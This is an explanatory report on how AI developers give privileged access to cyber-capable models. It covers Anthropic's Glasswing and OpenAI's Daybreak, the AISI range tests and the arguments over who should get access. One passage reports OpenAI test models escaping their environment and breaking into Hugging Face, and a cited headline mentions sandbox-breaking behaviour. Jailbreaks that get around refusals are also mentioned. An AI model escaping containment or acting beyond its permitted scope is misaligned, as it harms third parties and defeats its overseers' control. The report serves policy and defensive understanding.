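# Privileged access for the military and cyber defenders to AI models that can attack computer systems

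## What these AI tools do and what privileged access means

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. They are general-purpose language models, the same kind of system that drafts letters and writes computer code. Privileged access means giving this capability in full to chosen companies, government agencies or armed forces, while everyone else gets a more restricted model or none. In a prominent case, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic kept it off general release and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

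### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. Mythos Preview found one that had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers, for 17 years. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-4747, was in the component that shares files across a network. It is a stack buffer overflow, an old and well-understood kind of flaw. The program copies incoming data into a space of fixed size, and any data that run past the end overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the code that the machine will run next. An attacker who controls the excess data can therefore set that address.

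*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how a model finds a vulnerability. Someone gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. The exploit for FreeBSD was a "ROP chain", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. This technique strings together fragments of code already on the target, so an attacker doesn't have to insert new code. The exploit gave control of the operating system's core from across the network.

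At that point the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds it or attackers first use it. Mosk explains that the finder customarily tells the vendor privately and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before details become public. An authorised body assigns the catalogue number, and the public record usually appears with a fix and a security advisory. FreeBSD published its advisory on 26 March 2026 and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". A sceptical flyingpenguin blog post, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, dates the model's availability inside Anthropic to 24 February and adds that Carlini confirmed by email that he had used the model to find this flaw. The fix therefore came about a month at most after the discovery.

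The last stage is installation, which the vendor doesn't control. A fix protects nobody until the people who run the servers install it, and by then the advisory has alerted everyone else to the flaw. A third party also publicly exploited the FreeBSD flaw, as flyingpenguin points out. Mosk cites research in which attacks on a vulnerability rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Another flaw was in software that runs simulated computers inside a real one. In April, Anthropic withheld even the name of that project because no fix existed yet.

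Up to the moment of the report, the model's work on FreeBSD would have been the same whoever had asked for it. A maintainer who receives a claimed flaw has to know whether it is real, and the most convincing proof is a working exploit. Mosk writes that AI finds memory flaws like this one most easily because they make a program crash or trip an automatic checker, so a model can verify its own guess with almost no effort. The same crash shows a defender that the report deserves attention and shows an attacker where to start. The capability is therefore called dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack.

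Once a vulnerability is confirmed, an attacker can stop at one working exploit, while a defender still has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, and get it onto every affected machine. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of American experts, starts from this asymmetry and argues that attackers are likely to gain first, because AI speeds up reconnaissance and discovery more readily than patching, though defenders may come out ahead in the long run. This is the appeal of differential access, which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Its simplest form is a head start, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' use of a comparable one.

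### What independent testers found

Automated scanners have long been able to find certain flaws, such as those that let a visitor slip database commands into a web form. Carrying an attack from machine to machine across a whole network is much harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks to test whether AI models can do this. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, and no earlier model had finished any. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, in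 which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and which no model had completed before April 2025.

AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already had access, because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. About a month later, a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May.

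On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders deliberately did not build in an attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending themselves, helped review the design. The model starts on a machine with a network connection but no login credentials for the company's systems. To succeed, it must recover the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division.

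Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, with another run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

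The caveats are many, and some cut deep. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe public use. (For privileged access this caveat weighs less than usual, since the privileged user is the one for whom a developer relaxes the safeguards.) A misconfigured router matters more. It let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the runs show what a model can do once inside a network and say little about how it would get in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists others:

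- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched or responded.
- A set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, was off for technical reasons.
- The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

However, AISI thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget, a human steering them, or a better harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow). Infosecurity Magazine reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told readers not to take the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided.

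Results on real products are more mixed. The evaluation firm Irregular tests whether models can find zero-days in actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". Both did better on the hard set than on the medium one, so the grades may not match difficulty very closely. OpenAI nonetheless rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical", which it defines as being able to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

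Sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was so exceptional. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence, records their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Flyingpenguin adds that ordinary models can reproduce the FreeBSD find. That objection has some force, but anyone who repeats a find after publication already knows which module to search. Benchmark results also conflict. On ExploitBench, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses to score how many attack goals a model achieves, Mosk reports 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging the offensive or defensive capabilities of such systems, so the exact size of the lead is hard to settle.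 There is much less doubt that the best models of 2026 can do things that scanners and earlier models could not.

### What a developer can share

A developer with such a model can share four things. The first is the full model, which the recipient can use on any target it chooses, subject to the terms of use. The developer can allow this without handing over the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, which suggests that members pay to use a hosted model and hold no copy. The second is a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one. Mosk reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI offer these to vetted security professionals, and OpenAI's programme for widening such access is called Daybreak. The third is a testing service, in which the developer or a contractor runs the model against a client's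 systems and the client sees only the results. Fourth, the developer can keep the model to itself and share only the findings, which were all that FreeBSD's maintainers needed to repair their flaw.

These arrangements carry very different risks. A company with the full model could use it to attack someone else's network, while one that receives a single finding can misuse only that flaw. But a company that receives only findings depends on someone else to decide where to look, and someone has to check the findings. SecureWorld writes that by April 2026, validators under contract to Anthropic had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Developers usually sort users into access tiers, and everyone in a tier gets the same capability under the same safeguards and conditions. Leakage occurs when restricted capability, or what it has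 found, reaches people outside the intended tier. Examples include a stolen password to the model and a stolen email that describes an unfixed flaw.

Withholding a model and releasing it with safeguards carry different risks. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, outsiders had no account to misuse, but defenders outside the group with access couldn't use the model either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards, so anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's refusals, can use some of its capability to attack computer systems. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own offline tests and a programme of internal and outside testing. It also says it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

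Refusals also hinder honest users, because a request to confirm a flaw by exploiting it can look the same whoever sends it. Developers cannot easily leave hacking skill out of a model. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking, and the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer withhold it or enforce safeguards, because anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

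### Who wants access, and for what

AI developers want to sell capable models without arming criminals. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic planned for developers, software companies, researchers and governments to patch problems before users of the next generation of models find them. Software makers want to find the flaws in their own products before outsiders do. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, want warning and time because their older equipment may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections, as Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell says in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A model that finds a hundred new flaws may not help an operator that can't easily fix them.

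Civilian cyber agencies want to know what attackers will soon be able to do, so that they can advise everyone else. Intelligence services want to know this too. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, said in late 2026 that her agency was "with the labs" and that this gave it an "unusual and privileged view", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Intelligence services also break into computers, as do some armed forces, which defend their own networks and weapons too. A vulnerability is most useful for breaking in while nobody has reported it, so the interests of these services and forces conflict directly with the software maker's.

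Individuals found just over half of the vulnerabilities in Mosk's sample, which runs from January 2024 to October 2026. The sources he searched credit vendors' own teams with only about 4%, though the finder is unknown for roughly a quarter. Many independent researchers earn their living from bug bounties, which vendors pay for valid reports. These researchers want the same tools as the companies whose code they search, but they did not get Mythos Preview.

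There are four competing positions on who should have the full capability. The first is that developers should begin with a small group of trusted defenders, so that shared code is repaired before attackers have comparable tools. This group would include, above all, keystone defenders, the organisations whose software or services many others depend on. The second is that every defender who can prove who they are and what they are defending should have access, because most of the organisations under attack will never belong to a small group. The third is that the state should have first claim, because a capability this useful for espionage and war is a matter of national security before it is a product. The fourth is that restricting access gains little time, because comparable models spread anyway, and meanwhile shuts out defenders who could have used the tools.

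## The case for starting with a small group of trusted defenders

Attackers will probably have tools comparable to these models before long. Most organisations run code that a few others wrote. If those few get early access and repair the shared code first, everyone who installs the repaired version benefits without needing access to the model.

### Why a few organisations should go first

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, Anthropic predicted that the ability of AI models to attack computer systems would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using it safely. Eight weeks later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. The policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*,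 add that open-weight models have tended to lag the best models by about eight months. A state such as China could also build its own model, or copy one by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe its model as formidable and briefly unique, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. But the sceptics' own evidence supports it. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, as they claim, then comparable tools were arriving sooner than Anthropic expected. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it released in February, as highly capable at cyber tasks. This evidence also suggests that the defenders' head start may be shorter than Anthropic expected. The argument for a head start depends on attackers catching up eventually, since otherwise there would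 be no hurry, but not within weeks, since the defenders would then have no time to fix anything.

The dependence on a few suppliers is easier to show. According to figures that Ee, Kraprayoon and their co-authors gathered in 2025, Windows ran on about 73% of the world's desktop computers, Linux had about 63% of the server market, and the security company CrowdStrike served roughly 60% of the Fortune 500. Attackers exploited this kind of dependence in the SolarWinds compromise, when they put malicious code into a routine update from one maker of IT-management software, which went to some 18,000 organisations.

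It is less clear that fixing shared code protects everyone downstream. Fixes work best before release, when the maker can remove a flaw and nobody has to install anything. Customers who already run a flawed version have reason to test a fix first, because a faulty update can itself cause damage, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024 when it disrupted airports around the world. Many break-ins also owe little to the maker's code. Ee and his co-authors attributed all five of the well-known attacks or campaigns they examined against critical infrastructure wholly or mostly to how the operators had set up their systems. In 2021 attackers entered Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, through a remote-access connection that had no second login check, so a repair to shared software would not have kept them out. The argument therefore covers the large class of flaws in widely used products, but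 not weaknesses in how operators set up their systems.

The group should be small because each extra user adds an account that someone could steal or abuse. Large software makers and security companies also have the staff to guard the model and act on what it finds. But they are already prime targets for foreign intelligence services, and when there are only a few members, an attacker knows where to look.

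Ee and Kraprayoon call the time gained an "adaptation buffer", a term they take from other researchers. It is the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability, which society can use to build resilience. The buffer includes all the work needed in that time, from writing patches to preparing hospitals to run new tools. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals because cases arrived faster than staff could treat them, and AI could likewise find flaws faster than developers can check and fix them.

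Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the leading proponents of starting with a small group, do not think it is enough by itself. They think restricted access could fail as China's Covid-19 lockdown did if defenses don't improve while it lasts. China kept the virus out for two years, but it used less potent vaccines, reached too few of its elderly, and suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools that a water utility could run, and sending engineers to install them.

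### A framework for deciding who gets access

Ee, Kraprayoon and their co-authors set out a general method in May 2025, eleven months before Glasswing, in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches to differential access, with more restrictive approaches for more dangerous models.

Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, even as open-weight models, and encourages defenders to adopt them through early access or subsidies. Manage Access suits medium risks, with identity checks, finer control over what each user can do, and priority for defenders whose work protects others. Deny by Default suits the highest risks, such as a model that gives a criminal gang the abilities of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so fast that the usual process for disclosing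 them no longer works. Only a few selected users get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. A developer can mix the approaches, but under all of them it should look for ways to give defenders an advantage.

To choose between them, a developer works through six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do in attack and defence, what later versions may do, and what others could build on it.
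2. Set a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries.
3. Assess the defenders who could serve that goal and select among them.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the policies, partnerships and support that the approach needs.
6. Put technical controls in place, including identity checks, limits on capability, and monitoring.

The developer studies the defenders before it decides how restrictive to be, because a model's power alone does not determine who should have it. The framework grades that power on AISI's scale, which runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's grade is the highest level it reaches in any kind of task, so a model that reaches level 2 in one and level 5 in another is a level 5 model.

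Developers judge defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity means how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can use AI tools. Criticality means how much of the digital world, or of essential services such as power and water, depends on it. Every candidate should first meet a baseline: moderately good security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee its own use of AI, and a record of resolving incidents. Developers can then consider market share, the number of downstream organisations, outside audits, staff with AI skills, and ties to hostile countries.

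Keystone defenders score high on both criticality and maturity. Many operators of power grids and water systems score high on criticality but low on maturity. The framework gives them priority too, but advises developers to reach them mainly through the vendors who already supply their security. A third group, the "force multipliers", scores low on criticality and high on maturity. It includes independent researchers, bug-bounty hunters, universities and similar bodies that can adopt the tools quickly and find flaws in other people's software. They come second in priority, and because they are numerous and hard to supervise, they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous. Roughly this happened with Mythos Preview, which independent researchers did not get.

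For Manage Access, Ee and his co-authors sketch three tiers as an example:

| Tier | Who | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keystone defenders, such as makers of operating systems and security products | The full model with minimal safeguards and extra tools, enough to automate clearly malicious operations |
| 2 | Other trusted defenders, such as start-ups, smaller infrastructure security vendors and researchers | Reduced safeguards, enough to write a trial exploit for a flaw but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target |
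| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use requests |

The line between the top two tiers separates proving that a flaw is real from using it in an attack. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a developer has to recognise it from a user's requests, and according to the framework, some of the filters for this still needed research.

### Lending the model or keeping it

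IAPS illustrates the framework with four schemes, which developers can combine. Scheme A promotes access for companies that build security products for critical infrastructure, mostly energy. These companies get early use of models and higher usage limits, while governments provide test sites and help operators adopt the results. Scheme B lets many authorised researchers make dual-use requests, such as asking for a trial exploit, that filters block for everyone else. The researchers prove their identity and accept closer logging. Only Schemes C and D are relevant to starting with a small group.

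Scheme C is a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders. If AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, patching after release becomes too slow, especially for a product with a billion users. A developer would therefore form a small coalition to search its members' software for flaws before release, speed up patching, and look for intruders in their networks. Governments and bodies such as the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, could join.

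The members compete with one another, so they would need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets. Governments might have to protect them from antitrust claims, in terms narrow enough to avoid entrenching the largest firms. Ee and his co-authors also suggest removing abilities the group doesn't need, such as biology, in case an insider misuses the model. Elsewhere they suggest a common rule giving major software makers 90 days with a new capability to search their own systems.

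Scheme D is for a model so dangerous that its owner will not lend it even to companies like these. The operator, either a government or the developer, keeps the model, uses it to attack other organisations' systems with their permission, as a hostile state would, and tells them what it found. Such an exercise can take a human team weeks or months, and few people have the skill to do it, so an automated service could reach far more defenders. The operator could also simply notify software makers of flaws the model discovers. Either approach would address the "offensive overhang" described in the framework, in which defenders are kept from the best tools while hostile states build or steal their own.

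Scheme D gives outsiders no model to misuse, but clients would have to trust the operator with access to sensitive systems. If an intelligence service ran it, clients might reasonably fear that it would keep some of the flaws for its own use. They might also learn very little, because the operator could release only general lessons and hide its techniques. A private developer would have to recover its costs, and the organisations most in need of testing might be unable to pay. Whoever ran the service would hold both the best attacking tool and an up-to-date record of many organisations' weaknesses. Scheme C gives the model to more organisations but leaves information about each company's weaknesses with that company. It looks better for makers of widely used software, who know their code and can repair it, while Scheme D makes more sense for organisations that could not run the model safely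 themselves.

### Project Glasswing as Anthropic built it

Glasswing is the closest thing to a real trial of Scheme C. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic expected them to look for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

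The $100 million in usage credits was meant to cover most of this work during the preview. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Members agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

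Glasswing resembles Scheme C, and Ee and Kraprayoon point out that their 2025 report had already named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as suitable members. All three joined. But Glasswing departed from the plan in several ways. A private company convened the group and chose its members, although it was in discussions with US officials. The model was general-purpose, not a tool with the unneeded skills removed. JPMorganChase is also an odd keystone because, although a great deal depends on the bank, other companies do not build their products on its code as they do on Linux. About 50 organisations had the model and the public had no version of it, so the April programme was arguably nearer to Deny by Default than to Manage Access, where the framework places Scheme C.

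On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. Many were vendors whose code others rely on, and the group extended the programme to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate is a test of criticality, and the security requirements serve as part of the test of maturity. The expansion also widened the programme's purpose beyond the original software makers to include organisations whose failure would directly cause great harm. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) cites reports that the new members included Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic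 had not published a full list.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic gave the programme's members Claude Mythos 5 and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The US government then suspended access to both models with an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations", with the government's approval, according to announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

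In August Anthropic began to share the model's results without sharing the model. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Security companies could build the model into their own products on similar terms. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Keeping the model with the operator is also the main idea of Scheme D. But Scheme D would attack a customer's live systems, whereas Claude Security reads the customer's source code and so would not have found the missing login check at Colonial Pipeline.

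Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations. On 6 October, it merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, which has the fewest blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they needed no new approval for models they already used. Anthropic and the US government review other applicants for this tier together. These applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids or flight controls, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Approved organisations can normally have up to 25 users in the tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page, as it stood on 2 December 2026.

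For six months, then, Mythos-class models went only to a hand-picked group or reached others through a restricted product. By December, an individual researcher with proof of identity and a record of security work could apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released in November, and expect an answer in about two days. Members of the old group kept a smaller advantage. Anthropic also tested another of its models, Opus 5.5, on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, and it completed 34 of 50 trials under Red Team safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that this is effectively the same as the model's score with no safeguards.

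A single head start may also not be enough for defenders to clear out the flaws. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Each new model may therefore find flaws in software that an earlier one has already searched. If so, keystone defenders need early access to every important new model, and a programme designed to be temporary becomes a standing one.

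### What its defenders concede

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that holding a model back delays its benefits. Mythos Preview could do far more than find flaws, so Anthropic also withheld a better tool for programmers and scientists. The delay was short for most people, because Fable 5 arrived nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, and Anthropic expected its safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. People whose work involved cybersecurity or biology waited longer, since Fable 5 passed most of their questions in those fields to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version. That speed could mean either that the buffer worked, since Anthropic used it to develop safeguards, or that the original alarm was excessive.

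They also concede that restricted access makes a developer's claims hard to check. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem at launch by publishing cryptographic hashes of flaws that it could not yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published. This guards against claims invented afterwards, but a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is serious. AISI's tests are better evidence of what the model can do. The results inside member companies are harder to verify. Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities rests on a survey of some partners, with 33 reports in total, and the organisations did not all sort their findings in the same way. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its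 most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but outsiders have no good way to test either number.

The most serious drawback is the divide between members and everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in the security business used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their early access to Mythos Preview may have helped them against rivals as well as attackers. The framework warned in 2025 that badly designed access tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and even invite lawsuits. Ee and Kraprayoon add that the first Glasswing cohort was weighted heavily toward large American firms, while many hospitals, utilities and ports have long spent too little on security and lose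 skilled staff to banks.

The usual reply is that outsiders do not need the model, because they receive the repaired software. This helps a hospital running an unpatched version of Windows if somebody there installs the patch, but it does not fix weaknesses in a hospital's own custom software or network setup, which no member of the group is going to examine. Anthropic itself wrote, when it enlarged the programme to about 200 members in June, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools.

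## The case for access for every verified defender

Supporters of broad access would start with those hundreds of thousands of organisations instead of reaching them last. A criminal who wants a ransom can skip Microsoft and try one hospital or school district after another until he finds an unpatched server or a badly configured login page. Most organisations with such weaknesses are not in any developer's group of partners, so protecting 50 or even 200 very important companies leaves them exposed.

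OpenAI is the main advocate of this view. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after Project Glasswing launched, the company argued that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". On this view, anyone doing real defensive work should get some access, but they should have to prove more to get more dangerous help. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position because verified defenders are also its customers.

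### Why breadth might be worth the risk

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that malicious groups can do real harm without the most advanced models, because even "capable mid-tier systems" give them a useful advantage. If she is right, keeping the best model from a hospital's security team does not weaken the people attacking the hospital today. This is a fair point but a limited one, because mid-tier models may also be enough for many defenders, and attackers who do damage with weak tools would presumably do more with strong ones.

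A small group also can't do most defensive work for everyone else. Apple can repair its operating system for all its customers at once, but a county government's own staff or contractors have to check its logs for signs of a break-in and work out what a strange program on the payroll server does. When they ask an AI model for help, they may sound much like an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

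In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's responders could not use the most capable models during the incident, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. A defender responding to a break-in can't wait for a place in an access programme. That is an argument for broad access, but it also means that identity checks help only defenders who applied beforehand.

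OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring extra risk, both from users who misuse them and from models that misbehave on their own. To limit this risk, OpenAI verifies who the users are, secures their accounts, monitors what they do and relaxes the safeguards gradually. Whether thousands of people can have access at a tolerable risk therefore depends on the details of the scheme.

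### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, the programme began with a limited set of partner organisations and with automated identity checks, so that people doing security work would meet fewer refusals. In April OpenAI added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* reported that the programme had grown to thousands of verified users, at a time when about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview. OpenAI's action plan of 29 April, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), aimed to "democratize" AI-powered defence. Infosecurity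 Magazine reported that OpenAI promised in the plan to extend the programme to governments at every level and to smaller operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by 7 May. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, so that they could review code, analyse malware, write rules for detecting attacks and check that a patch works. A smaller set of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

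In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests before they reach a general model, though the model can still refuse them. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find flaws, write exploits and test defences.

OpenAI's help page for Daybreak sets out how a defender got in, as the rules stood on 30 November 2026:

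- **Application.** Any adult can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses, apart from a few exceptions for individuals, and a company's administrator must submit its application. Governments have a separate form.
- **Review.** OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use, and may ask for information that verifies its identity. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.
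- **Activation.** Approval alone changes nothing. An administrator must turn on reduced refusals for particular staff or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user must then switch them on, because the default is off.
- **Scope.** Members may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers.

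Account security has become stricter since the spring. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake page captures a password. Organisations could instead attest that their own staff login had this protection. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. These measures are aimed at stolen accounts and do nothing about approved users who lie about what they are doing.

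OpenAI relies on monitoring and legal attestations for that. Customers with an arrangement called Zero Data Retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing if they want the newest specialist model. OpenAI also urges customers to run the models in isolated environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them, though in August it only "strongly encouraged" Codex users to turn this reviewer on.

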